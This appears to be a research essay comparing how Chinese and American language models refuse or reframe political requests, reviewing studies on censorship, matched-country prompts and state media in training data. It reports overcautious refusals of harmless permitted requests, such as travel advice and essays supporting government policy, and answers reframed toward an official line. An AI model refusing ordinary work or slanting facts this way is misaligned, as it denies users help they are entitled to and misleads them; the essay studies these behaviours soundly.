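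One of Pan and Xu's anecdotes may be stronger evidence against the corpus explanation than the 30 questions are. When they asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao could be the reason. The Chinese web has plenty of advice on visiting the Great Wall, and it's hard to see which users would object to it. Either an overcautious filter or political training that generalized badly would explain the refusal, but a single refusal may also be a fluke.

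### A model from before the rules

The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. That gives Pan and Xu a rough before-and-after comparison:

1. ChatGLM, released before the Measures, refused 10 percent of the time, and the Chinese models released afterwards refused 32 to 60 percent.
2. American models changed little over the same period.
3. So the Measures may have raised refusals in Chinese models.

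They offer this only as suggestive evidence and point out that ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its openness. ChatGLM is also a single model, and its refusal rate is 22 points below that of the closest Chinese model, Ernie Bot. BaiChuan and Ernie Bot both came out under the Measures and have the same regulator, yet their rates differ by 28 points, so a 22-point gap could arise without a change in the law.

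ChatGLM refused 10 percent of the questions before the Measures took effect, significantly more than GPT-3.5, which refused none. This makes it harder to attribute Chinese models' refusals to the Measures alone. Zhipu may have anticipated the Measures, or followed the older censorship rules for internet companies. A stronger test would compare successive models from one developer, released before and after August 2023.

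Pan and Xu make no causal claim, because their study is observational and cross-sectional, and they can't rule out that training data and engineering choices contributed. They also held the wording of each question constant, although calling Ai Weiwei an artist instead of a pro-democracy activist might have changed the answers. They do claim that their main conjecture, deliberate restriction by companies complying with the state, holds up under their checks. It does, but so does the effect of the training corpus, at least for inaccurate answers.

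### Newer models refuse less and reframe more

Seven of the nine models date from 2023 and are now obsolete. Zhipu, for instance, had moved from ChatGLM to GLM-4.6V by January 2026, and Meta had reached Llama 3.2 by September 2024. DeepSeek's early 2025 model and GPT-4o also have successors. The table's refusal rates are best read as a record of the first generation of models under the Measures.

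The gap between Chinese and Western models remains. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (October 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. The analysis came from Hirundo, a startup that offers its own fix, and included no figures for Western models. Nous Research, a Texas lab, found propaganda in 22 percent of answers from Qwen3.8-27B, against about 1 percent for the Western models it tested, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*. Nous was promoting its own retrained version of Qwen at the time, so its numbers need independent confirmation.

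The most thorough recent comparison is the August 2026 study *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, by Yang and colleagues. The researchers tested seven Chinese models, Mistral's Pixtral and Meta's Llama 3.2, all open-weight models that take images as well as text and were released between August 2024 and January 2026. They showed the models 200 images on ten sensitive topics, such as Xinjiang and Tibet, and asked for descriptions in Chinese and English. In further tests, they degraded some images, in some cases to silhouettes, or gave the subject's name without any picture. They collected 21,708 answers in total.

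Yang and colleagues mainly measure state-aligned framing, in which an answer advances the government's official account of the subject, for example by describing the tanks on Chang'an Avenue in 1989 as a military parade. Searching for refusal phrases caught 73 percent of open refusals but only 4.6 percent of these reframed answers, so they had two American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judge every answer. Three human experts checked a sample of 200. Measured against the experts' majority view, both models missed more than half of the state-aligned answers but rarely flagged an answer wrongly. The experts agreed only modestly with one another about what counted as state-aligned framing.

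Chinese models framed 12.9 percent of answers in the state's favour, compared with 4.0 percent for the other two models. That ratio of 3.2 is based on Claude's judgements, and it was about 1.6 when GPT-5.5 or the human majority judged the answers. The difference between the two groups of models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though a significant difference would be hard to detect with only two non-Chinese models. Open refusals made up about 4 percent of answers overall. But when the researchers named a subject and asked the model to introduce it, which is close to Pan and Xu's format, refusals rose to 25 percent and framing in the state's favour to 36.5 percent.

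This study also repeats two of Pan and Xu's checks and gets a different result for language. State-aligned framing appeared in 16.0 percent of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9 percent of answers to English ones, a gap of about 10 points, compared with about 9 points between Chinese and other models. So the premise that language matters much less than origin doesn't hold when the measure is framing instead of refusal. Yang and colleagues don't use the language gap as evidence against the corpus explanation, because it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

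Their sensitivity check agrees with Pan and Xu's. Chinese models framed 18.4 percent of answers on 155 highly sensitive images, compared with 5.9 percent for the other models. On 45 milder images, the rates were 3.5 and 0.4 percent. The gap was therefore 9.3 points larger on the highly sensitive images (a difference-in-differences), but with GPT-5.5 as the judge this fell to 4.7 points and was not significant. The researchers think the training corpus alone can't easily explain the result. I disagree, for the same reason as with the Baidu search. They rated an image highly sensitive if its subject had a record of censorship or state suppression, and the Chinese web covers those subjects least and most one-sidedly.

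The result also depends on subtracting the rates rather than dividing them. By ratio, Chinese models are about three times as likely as the others to frame sensitive images and over nine times as likely to frame mild ones. The second ratio is almost meaningless because it rests on two framed answers out of 540, so the mild images provide little information.

The study's main contribution is a comparison within one company. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from August 2024 to November 2025, state-aligned framing rose from 4.8 percent to 7.2, 21.4 and then 33.0 percent. Refusals went from 9.0 percent to 5.4, 2.0 and then 4.6 percent, so counting only refusals would make Qwen seem to have become more open.

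Yang and colleagues consider the trend consistent with changes in post-training, and hard to explain by limited skill or an unchanging corpus. All the models come from the same company, which removes one confound. But they also grew from 7 to 9 billion parameters, the last has a different architecture, and the corpus may have changed. Newer models might also reframe more pictures because they recognize more of them, since a model can't reframe a detention camp it doesn't recognize in a photograph. The newer answers were also much longer, with a median of about 800 characters compared with 200, which leaves more room for an official phrase.

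### Measuring a developer's ideology

A model can answer every question and still be ideologically biased. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) measured this in 19 models, four of them Chinese, by asking about 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. To avoid asking for opinions directly, they first asked a model to describe someone, such as Edward Snowden. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of that person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. To compare groups of models, they tagged each person with ideological labels, such as support for human rights or for the Chinese government, and averaged the scores.

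One study compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. The American models were significantly warmer mainly towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were warmer towards Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because this comparison changes both the developer and the language, it doesn't show how much each contributes. Separate analyses by language and by region found that both matter.

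Buyl and colleagues infer from the regional differences that design choices matter as well as the text available in each language. These choices include selecting texts for the corpus, so the inference doesn't separate the corpus effect from post-training. They say they did not aim to identify causes, since most developers publish too little.

Their method also excludes much of what Pan and Xu counted. They compared each description with the person's Wikipedia summary and filtered out poor responses, so they would presumably have removed an answer that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. The method therefore measures only the tone of roughly accurate answers. Having each model grade its own answers may also hide some of the bias, if a model trained on the official line rates that line as neutral.

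The results suggest that strong political differences between models can arise without Chinese-style rules. The largest regional contrast was between models from Arab countries and all the others. Within the United States, Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures more than xAI's Grok did. Among Chinese models, Baidu's was friendlier to China and Russia, while Alibaba's leaned more towards the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market and Alibaba for an international one. If so, a company's target market affects how far its model departs from Western views, even among companies that answer to the same regulator.

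Broader tests of ideology often find much less difference. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) used prompts about American politics and found no statistically significant link between a model's region and its ideology. This null result is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Chinese and Western models differing mainly on subjects that matter to Beijing, since a general difference in political culture should also have appeared on American questions.

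## Matched prompts that separate political refusal from general caution

A Chinese model may refuse many political questions because its developer made it cautious about everything. Researchers can test this by sending the model the same request twice, once about China and once about another country, since general caution affects both answers.

### Why changing the country works

Suppose a model's refusal rate for a request is the sum of two parts:

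rate(request, country) = g(request) + s(request, country)

Here g is the model's wariness of that kind of request anywhere in the world, and s is whatever the country adds. Subtracting the rate for France from the rate for China removes g:

rate(request, China) − rate(request, France) = s(request, China) − s(request, France)

A model that refuses to help organize a strike no matter which country the prompt names has a large general caution term g and a gap of zero. The subtraction doesn't isolate political refusal if the prompts differ in anything besides the country, as they did in the baseline that Qiu and colleagues used for DeepSeek's R1.

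Liu and colleagues avoided the problem in their September 2026 study by writing the requests from templates. In each request, an ordinary citizen asks for help with something peaceful and lawful. The requests cover 18 policies, such as a minimum wage, press registration and voter-ID rules. The citizen either supports or opposes the government's policy, and wants either to organize other people (for a strike, petition, boycott, sit-in, protest or public meeting) or to write something alone. Each combination has three versions, which name China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, for a total of 216 requests (18 × 2 × 2 × 3).

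One prompt is a request for help organizing a strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan against the Chinese government's minimum-wage policy. The foreign version uses Lyon, Marseille and the French government instead, and the invented version uses Riverton, Oakvale and "the government". The rest of the wording is identical. Liu and colleagues also added 12 apolitical controls, such as a book drive and a blood donation day.

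They sent the requests in English to ten models, each time in a new conversation:

- four American models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash
- four Chinese models: ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6
- two small open-weight models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B

Two AI reviewers judged whether each answer was a refusal. On a sample of 480 answers, their labels closely matched those of human coders.

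### Refusals by country

The table shows the percentage of political requests that each group refused. The last column is arithmetic from the other columns.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place | China minus foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (4) | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 62.1 |
| American (4) | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 22.9 |
| Small open-weight (2) | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 14.6 |

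If general caution depends only on the request, it can't explain the Chinese models' gap of 62.1 points. For example, Kimi wrote a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

Subtracting the American models' gap gives the difference-in-differences:

(86.1 − 24.0) − (22.9 − 0.0) = 62.1 − 22.9 = 39.2 points

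This figure is arithmetic on the published rates, and it has no margin of error attached.

The invented places tested whether the Chinese models react to any unfamiliar place name. The models' refusal rate was 4.5 percentage points higher for invented places than for foreign democracies, and the true difference was within 10 points according to a statistical test. But many of the invented names, such as Springfield and Georgetown, sound American, so the models may have treated these places like foreign democracies.

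The averages combine companies with very different results. Doubao refused 98.6 percent of the requests about China and 61.1 percent of the foreign requests, a gap of about 38 points. Kimi refused 84.7 percent and 11.1 percent, a gap of about 74 points. A researcher who asked only about China would call Doubao the more censored model, although its gap is much smaller. The gap is 79 points for DeepSeek and 58 for Qwen.

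Doubao's gap probably understates its political refusal, though. Doubao refuses so many of the foreign prompts that the gap can be at most 38.9 points, and some of those refusals may be a side effect of political training.

### Organizing and writing alone

Liu and colleagues varied the type of activity because earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but remove posts that could lead people to act together. If a model has learned the same priorities, it should refuse requests to organize people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organizers support the government.

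On average, the Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of requests to organize and 32.6 percent of requests to write something alone, a difference of 27.1 points. They refused requests opposing the government only 15.0 points more often than requests supporting it. They also refused requests to organize in support of the government (53.7 percent) more often than requests to write alone against it (41.7 percent). Organizing raised Doubao's refusals by 49 points and Qwen's by 42, but DeepSeek refused slightly less often when the citizen wanted to organize.

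This evidence for political training is weaker than the country gap. American models also refused organizing requests more often, by 14.5 points, and safety teams in any country might be wary of requests to gather a crowd. The apolitical controls partly address this. The regression results imply that the Chinese models refused three of 24 requests to organize a harmless event and one of 24 matching requests to write about it alone, an 8-point difference that comes from only two answers. Subtracting those 8 points from the 27.1 leaves an extra effect of about 19 points for political organizing. This is statistically significant if the 18 policies count as the independent observations (p = 0.037) but not if the four models do (p = 0.26).

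The controls also can't measure a country gap, because the book drive is always in China and the blood donation day is always in France. They do limit how large the gap could be. Only four of the 48 answers to the controls were refusals, so the Chinese models refused at most four of the 16 harmless requests set in China. The name "Guangzhou" alone therefore doesn't set off most refusals.

Chinese models might also refuse opinion pieces because they can't tell them apart from calls to assemble. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking the four Chinese models, in Chinese, to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2 percent of the solo political requests as not mobilizing anyone, so an inability to tell the difference is unlikely to explain why they refuse them. Doubao refused to classify 61 of 72 prompts about political organizing in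 China but classified all the apolitical ones.

### Danger to the user

American companies have no Chinese regulator to satisfy at home, so their models' 22.9-point gap needs another explanation. One possibility is that the models have learned to protect their users. The police may well arrest someone who organizes a protest in Zhengzhou but are much less likely to do so in Lisbon, so a model could treat the two requests differently without any political training. In that case, general caution depends on the country as well as the request, and comparing China with democracies doesn't fully control for it.

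The American models' refusals fit this explanation. The published percentages imply that the four models refused 67 of their 864 political requests. Of those 67 refusals, 66 were about China and 65 involved organizing. The models refused about two-thirds of the requests for help organizing against the Chinese government and under a quarter of the requests for help organizing in its support. They almost never refused to help one person write something.

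Models also refuse more requests about other repressive countries. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. The models refused 34 percent of the requests about restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about permissive ones. The five restrictive countries enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, while the five permissive ones lack such laws or don't enforce them, according to the Board's *An Export We Don’t Want*.

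Claude Opus 4 gave the risk to individuals as one reason for declining, and Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons are unreliable evidence of why it refused. It doesn't settle on a cause for the gap, which could come from biases in the training data, later tuning or deliberate restrictions.

Concern for the user can't account for much of the Chinese models' behaviour, because they also refused requests that carry little risk. They refused 248 of 288 requests about China. Even if the other 40 were all requests to write something alone, the models refused at least 104 of the 144 requests of that kind, or 72 percent. The American models refused at most two. Half of the 144 requests are for writing that supports the government's policy, and it's hard to see how an essay in favour of a pension reform would endanger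 its author. By the same reasoning, the Chinese models refused at least 44 percent of those supportive requests.

Models could also object to some of the requests about China for a reason unrelated to danger. Six of the 18 policies concern elections, including campaign-finance rules and voter-ID requirements, and China has no contested national elections, so a model could reasonably object that the policy doesn't exist. But the American models received the same requests and almost always helped when the citizen was writing alone.

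Adding Vietnam, Russia or Saudi Arabia to the comparison would separate these explanations better. A model that refuses because protesting could endanger the user should respond similarly to requests for help organizing a protest in Hanoi or Wuhan, whereas a model with political training specific to China should help with the one in Hanoi.

### The same requests in Chinese

Liu and colleagues also gave the Chinese models the full set of requests in Chinese, though they call the labels for these answers preliminary. The effect of organizing was nearly the same in Chinese (29.2 points) as in English (27.1), but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank from about 62 points in English to 18.4 in Chinese.

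The country gap shrank partly because the models declined less openly in Chinese. They gave heavily qualified help, or sent the user to official channels without an outright refusal, in 23 percent of their answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. Liu and colleagues call these answers deflections, although many contain some of the requested help. Counting them as refusals widens the gap in Chinese to 32.3 points, so deflection accounts for about 14 of the roughly 44 points by which the gap shrank.

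Liu and colleagues don't identify the other cause, but there are plausible candidates. Someone writing in Chinese is more likely to be in China, so a model may be more cautious about a strike in Lyon when the request is in Chinese. Developers also have reason to write more careful examples in Chinese, since the national standard includes a bank of questions that a model must not refuse. A model trained on fewer political examples in English could have learned a cruder rule for English, such as refusing most requests that mention the Chinese government.

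The gap is smaller in Chinese than in English, which is evidence against the corpus effect as the main cause of the refusals. If censored Chinese text had taught the models to treat China differently, the gap should be at least as large in Chinese, even if some of the effect carries over between languages. This argument is weaker for deflections, because official Chinese text often advises people to use the proper channels, and a model could have learned that style in pretraining.

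### Eight models and 70 labellings

Liu and colleagues also made a more conventional comparison between developers, but its result was much less stable. They matched 58 political requests for help with harmful projects, such as rigging an election or planning a coup, with 58 nonpolitical requests of similar severity, such as help with hacking. They then tested whether the gap between the four Chinese models and the four American ones was larger on the political requests.

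The Chinese models refused 88.8 percent of the political requests and all of the others. The American models refused 64.7 and 94.3 percent. The difference-in-differences is:

(88.8 − 100.0) − (64.7 − 94.3) = −11.2 + 29.6 = 18.4 points

This 18.4 happens to match the country gap in Chinese, but the two figures are unrelated.

The estimate depends heavily on two American models. Gemini refused 20.7 percent of the political requests and GPT-4o refused 60.3 percent. GPT-5.5 refused 89.7 percent and Claude 87.9 percent, both within the range of the Chinese models. The estimate falls to 16.8 without GPT-4o and to −0.9 without either GPT-4o or Gemini. By the same arithmetic, removing only Gemini would bring it to about 7.

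Liu and colleagues used a randomization test to see how easily a difference of 18.4 points could arise by chance:

1. Take the eight models and ignore where they come from.
2. Choose any four and call them "Chinese". There are 8! / (4! × 4!) = 70 ways to do this.
3. Calculate the difference-in-differences for each of the 70 labellings.
4. Count how many are at least as large as the real one.

The result was p = 0.243, meaning that 17 of the 70 ways to divide these models into two groups of four separate them at least as sharply as nationality does.

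A thousand more requests would measure each model more precisely, but there would still be only 70 labellings. To get a p-value below 0.05, the real labelling would have to rank among the top three (3/70 = 0.043). Removing GPT-4o leaves 35 labellings. Removing Gemini as well leaves 15, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/15, or 0.067, so no result could be significant at the 0.05 level. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to statistics for grouped data, notes that randomization tests can sometimes be reliable with few groups. Even then, they may miss real differences.

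Developers' nationality isn't randomly assigned either, so even a tiny p-value would not show that regulation caused a difference. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) treats such tests as a benchmark in cases like this. If the data can't rule out "no effect" even when assignment is assumed to be random, there is no strong evidence of an effect without other strong assumptions. The 18.4-point difference does not meet this benchmark.

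The political requests are also a poor test of censorship. A model that won't help rig an election is doing what ordinary safety training teaches, so a high refusal rate could mean that Chinese companies trained their models well to refuse that kind of request.

The country comparison is much more reliable because it compares each model with itself. Gemini's general permissiveness affects its answers about Lyon and Guangzhou equally, so it doesn't change the gap between them. All four Chinese models had a country gap of at least about 38 points, but four models is still a small sample for generalizing to all Chinese developers.

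### Claims that criticize China

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, July 2026) makes a related comparison using newer models. The benchmark measures how readily models write social media posts promoting claims from state propaganda. To find out why some models decline, the researchers also tested 50 harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs. They put each claim to 19 models in four prompts, all in English. They counted a model as complying if its post kept the claim at full strength or made it stronger.

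The table shows the percentage of requests with which some of the models complied.

| Model | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96 | 18 | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | 88 | 24 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96 | 41 | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 77 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98 | 90 | 8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99 | 92 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70 | 83 | −14 |

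Quelle and colleagues count ten models with drops of under 10 points, including Claude Sonnet 5, whose rounded rates differ by exactly 10. The four Chinese models dropped 51 points on average, and the other 15 dropped 7 (calculated from the published drops).

The harmless and critical claims aren't matched, so the drop doesn't isolate China as cleanly as Liu and colleagues' comparison does. A post about mass detention is more serious than one about the Olympics in any country, and a cautious model might soften it for that reason alone. Such caution may explain the OpenAI models' drops of 12 to 18 points. To rule it out, researchers would need equally serious claims about other countries, for instance by pairing Tiananmen with the 1970 Kent State shootings. Still, caution about serious subjects is unlikely to explain a 78-point drop when most other models dropped by less than 19 points.

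Filters explain part of Kimi's drop in compliance. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 prompts about China before the model could answer, and Quelle and colleagues counted these as refusals. If Kimi had complied with the blocked prompts at the same rate as the others, it would have complied with about a third of the 200, and its drop would have been about 55 points instead of 64. Most of the drop would therefore remain without the visible blocks, but Quelle and colleagues can't tell whether it comes from training or other kinds of filtering.

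GLM 5.2 is the exception among the Chinese models. Its developer, Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, also made ChatGLM, which refused least often of the Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study. Z.ai has the same regulator as DeepSeek and Moonshot, so regulation alone doesn't produce a large drop. Z.ai may have trained GLM less strictly on politics, or done that training only in Chinese, which an English-only test would miss.

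### When the prompts are only roughly matched

Other researchers have varied the country more loosely, which makes their results harder to interpret. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), Yadav, Ortu and colleagues took prompts on subjects that China censors and had a DeepSeek model rewrite them for China, the United States, France, Russia, Italy and Israel. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused a request set in China but answered one set in France. The researchers list the country a prompt concerns as one factor that can affect refusals.

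The example fits Liu and colleagues' result, but it is weaker evidence of a boundary specific to China, because the rewriting changed much more than a place name. A prompt about Tibetan independence has to become a prompt about another dispute, which may be more or less sensitive in its own country. Only two of the seven models had a Chinese developer, and one of those was DeepSeek's modified version of Llama, which Meta, an American company, had pretrained.

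*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports how often models refuse to answer questions about political figures, grouped by the figures' country of birth. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often about Russian-born figures, so extra caution about a model's home country isn't unique to China. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan showed no clear difference for Chinese-born figures. This may be because biographical questions are a weaker test than requests for political help, or because Baidu restricts answers about politicians from every country.

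### What produces the boundary

The 62-point gap in Liu and colleagues' study shows that the Chinese models treat political activity in China differently from the same activity elsewhere, but it doesn't show at which stage of development this started. Censorship training, norms about criticizing one's own country, a filter on the deployed model and the training data could each make a model react to the word "Chinese".

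Liu and colleagues discuss three possible reasons why the refusals extend to harmless opinion writing. Companies may refuse too much because they face worse consequences for refusing too little, safety training on related subjects may have affected these requests too, or the models may have been influenced by state media in their training data. Their experiments can't show which explanation is right, and the reasons could differ between companies. For instance, Doubao refuses even to classify requests about organizing in China, which looks more like the result of a filter or a rule triggered by the subject than a judgement about whether to help.

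The 14.6-point gap for the two small open-weight models is an average of Llama and Qwen, so it could come from either or both. Liu and colleagues have published all 228 English prompts, so anyone could run them on a downloaded Qwen model on their own hardware. Any gap that remained couldn't come from Alibaba's servers, and testing earlier checkpoints of the same model could show when the gap first appeared.

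## What Chinese-language training text does by itself

Running a downloaded Qwen model rules out filtering on Alibaba's servers, but Alibaba still chose the training text and did the post-training. American developers also train their models on Chinese web text, but no Chinese regulator reviews those models. If an American model's answers are more favorable to Beijing when the question is in Chinese, a Chinese company's censorship training can't be the reason.

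Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this idea in six studies, published in Nature in May 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*. They looked for state-written text in a public web corpus, checked whether commercial models had memorized it, and trained a small model on it. They then compared models' answers across languages, in two studies of China and one of 37 other countries.

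*Censorship of online encyclopedias* (2021), by Yang and Roberts, studied the effect of censored training text before chatbots became common. Yang and Roberts compared Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with Chinese-language Wikipedia, which the Chinese government blocks. They trained word embeddings on each. Embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. Concepts such as democracy and freedom were near different adjectives in the two sets of embeddings. Because embeddings can't answer questions, the study couldn't show how much censored text would change a chatbot's answers.

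### State media on the open web

Waight and colleagues collected text that the state had demonstrably shaped, which they call state-coordinated media. It consisted of 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset with about 189 million Chinese documents. CulturaX comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many AI developers use.

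The search compared five-word sequences and scored each pair of documents from 0 (no overlap) to 1. A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. Two research assistants checked this cutoff by reading sample pairs. Among pairs just above it, one judged 86 percent to involve copying and the other 95 percent.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent. The rate was 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword, for pages that mention political leaders or institutions, and near the average for pages about soccer or the weather. Most matching pages shared passages with state articles rather than reprinting them in full. Only 12 percent came from a known government or news site, so most of this text reaches the corpus through other websites that copied it.

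The paper also reports that the share of state-coordinated documents, 1.64 percent, is 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same team for general readers, repeats this. The comparison is lopsided because the researchers counted state text wherever someone had copied it, but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, state-coordinated documents were 12 times as common.

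*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counts state media by website instead. Its open dataset holds 118 million articles in 114 languages, taken from a list of state media sites in FineWeb, a pair of cleaned web corpora for pretraining. State media account for 0.2 percent of FineWeb's Chinese pages, about an eighth of the 1.64 percent found in CulturaX. The counting method probably explains most of the difference. If only 12 percent of the CulturaX matches came from official or news sites, those sites supplied about 0.2 percent there too (0.12 × 1.64 percent). The agreement may be partly luck, since the two corpora and the lists of sites differ.

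Chinese state outlets also write for foreign readers. Li and colleagues found 2.35 million pages from them in the English corpus and 419,000 in all the other languages combined. These counts are rough, because the English corpus covers an extra year and both corpora contain repeated articles. Still, a model can pick up Beijing's account from English text too, so its English answers may not be an uninfluenced baseline.

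In the dataset, the share of English state media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. This rise needs careful interpretation. All state media together fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of English pages over the same period. The jump late in the period happened mainly because independent broadcasters blocked web crawlers. The "controlled" group also includes Voice of America, which the underlying database reclassified in 2025.

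Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, whose study found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it tested, also searched Common Crawl. They found content from 325 of 326 Chinese government and state media domains, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship. This shows that the text is in Common Crawl, but not how much of it a developer keeps after filtering.

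### Phrases that commercial models have memorized

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested five of the companies' models for memorized text. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages, and about as many phrases typical of the other pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and asked it to continue. A phrase counted as memorized if the continuation was a near copy of the real ending.

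The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. Official language is formulaic, so a model might guess an ending it had never read. To check this, the researchers estimated how predictable the phrases were and found the state phrases less predictable than the ordinary ones. A memorized phrase is good evidence that a model saw the text during training, but it doesn't show what share of the corpus came from the state.

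*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion website, reports higher memorization rates for newer models, in a test that covers GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Larger models generally memorize more, so the increase is plausible, but part of it may come from changes in the method. The researchers told the new models to continue the text without comment, and let them write up to 256 tokens (word fragments) instead of 64. The scoring program looked for the best match anywhere in the continuation, so longer continuations had more chances to match.

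### Adding Chinese text to Llama 2

Finding state media in a corpus doesn't show that it changes a model's answers. The ideal experiment would train many large models from scratch on different mixtures of text, which is far too expensive. Waight and colleagues approximated it with a small model:

1. They took the base checkpoint of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. It fits on one graphics processor and writes Chinese well enough not to produce random words. Meta had used very little Chinese text, so the model had probably seen almost no state-coordinated media.
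2. They continued the pretraining of three separate copies, each on a different set of Chinese documents.
3. They saved every copy after each 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000, which gave ten versions per set.
4. They fine-tuned all these versions, and the original Llama 2, on the same 6,706 instructions with answers, mostly in English, so that the models could respond to questions.
5. They asked every version 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's answer and picked the one more favourable to China.

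The result is a win rate, the percentage of questions on which GPT-4o preferred the retrained model's answer. An unchanged model would score about 50 percent.

The experiment used three sets of documents. The first is scripted news, which the government wrote. The second is articles that state-controlled newspapers published without a central script, matched to the scripted news by topic, year and length. The third is a random sample of Chinese web pages from CulturaX that had little or no overlap with state-coordinated media. The table summarizes the answers to one question in Chinese.

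| Extra training text (64,000 examples) | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| General web pages | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country |

All three sets made the model more favourable to the Chinese government, and scripted news had the strongest effect. After only 6,400 scripted examples, the win rate was almost 80 percent, or about 115 of the 144 questions. The researchers cut each example off at 512 tokens, so the examples totalled at most 3.3 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the text Llama 2 had already been trained on.

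A win rate measures how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much. An answer that adds one polite clause counts as a win, as does one that calls China a democracy. The researchers partly addressed this by having GPT-4o judge whether each answer, on its own, reflected positively on China, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

The difference between scripted and unscripted news is the best evidence that the state's wording matters, since the two sets cover similar subjects in the same newspapers. But the matching used only broad categories such as "local politics", so the scripted articles might still have covered grander occasions, which any newspaper would describe more flatteringly.

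The effect of the general web pages is harder to interpret. They contain little state-coordinated text, yet training on them also made the model's answers more favourable to Beijing. Chinese people may write more warmly about China, or the pages may lack criticism because censors deleted it. Some favourable answers were also plain mistakes. When asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the model trained on web pages said yes and described a multi-party system.

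#### How far the result carries over

The shift was largest when the researchers asked in Chinese and about China. Answers about other countries changed much less. Among the other languages tested with scripted news, traditional Chinese and Japanese showed the strongest effects and Korean a weaker one, in line with how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. English answers also became more favourable, but by less. This matters for Pan and Xu's comparison of Chinese and English prompts, which works only if training text in one language has little effect on answers in another.

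The effect is probably smaller in a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the Chinese articles last, and text from late in training tends to influence a model more. Its training data also included very little other Chinese text. When the researchers translated the instruction examples into Chinese, the effect of the scripted news shrank, and a commercial developer would normally include Chinese in post-training.

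The figure of 64,000 examples is also a little misleading, because the matched sets held 41,517 articles each, so the examples must include repeats or several pieces of the same article. None of this undermines the basic finding, which held up when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and with a setting that changed fewer of the model's weights. But they describe it as a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

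### The same question in Chinese and in English

If Chinese training text mainly affects answers in Chinese, commercial models should speak more favourably of Beijing when users write in Chinese. Waight and colleagues registered this prediction in advance and tested it on GPT-3.5. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers to the same question, one originally in Chinese and one in English. The researchers had translated each pair into a single language so the assistants couldn't tell which was which. On 70 prompts about China, the assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. On 191 prompts about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

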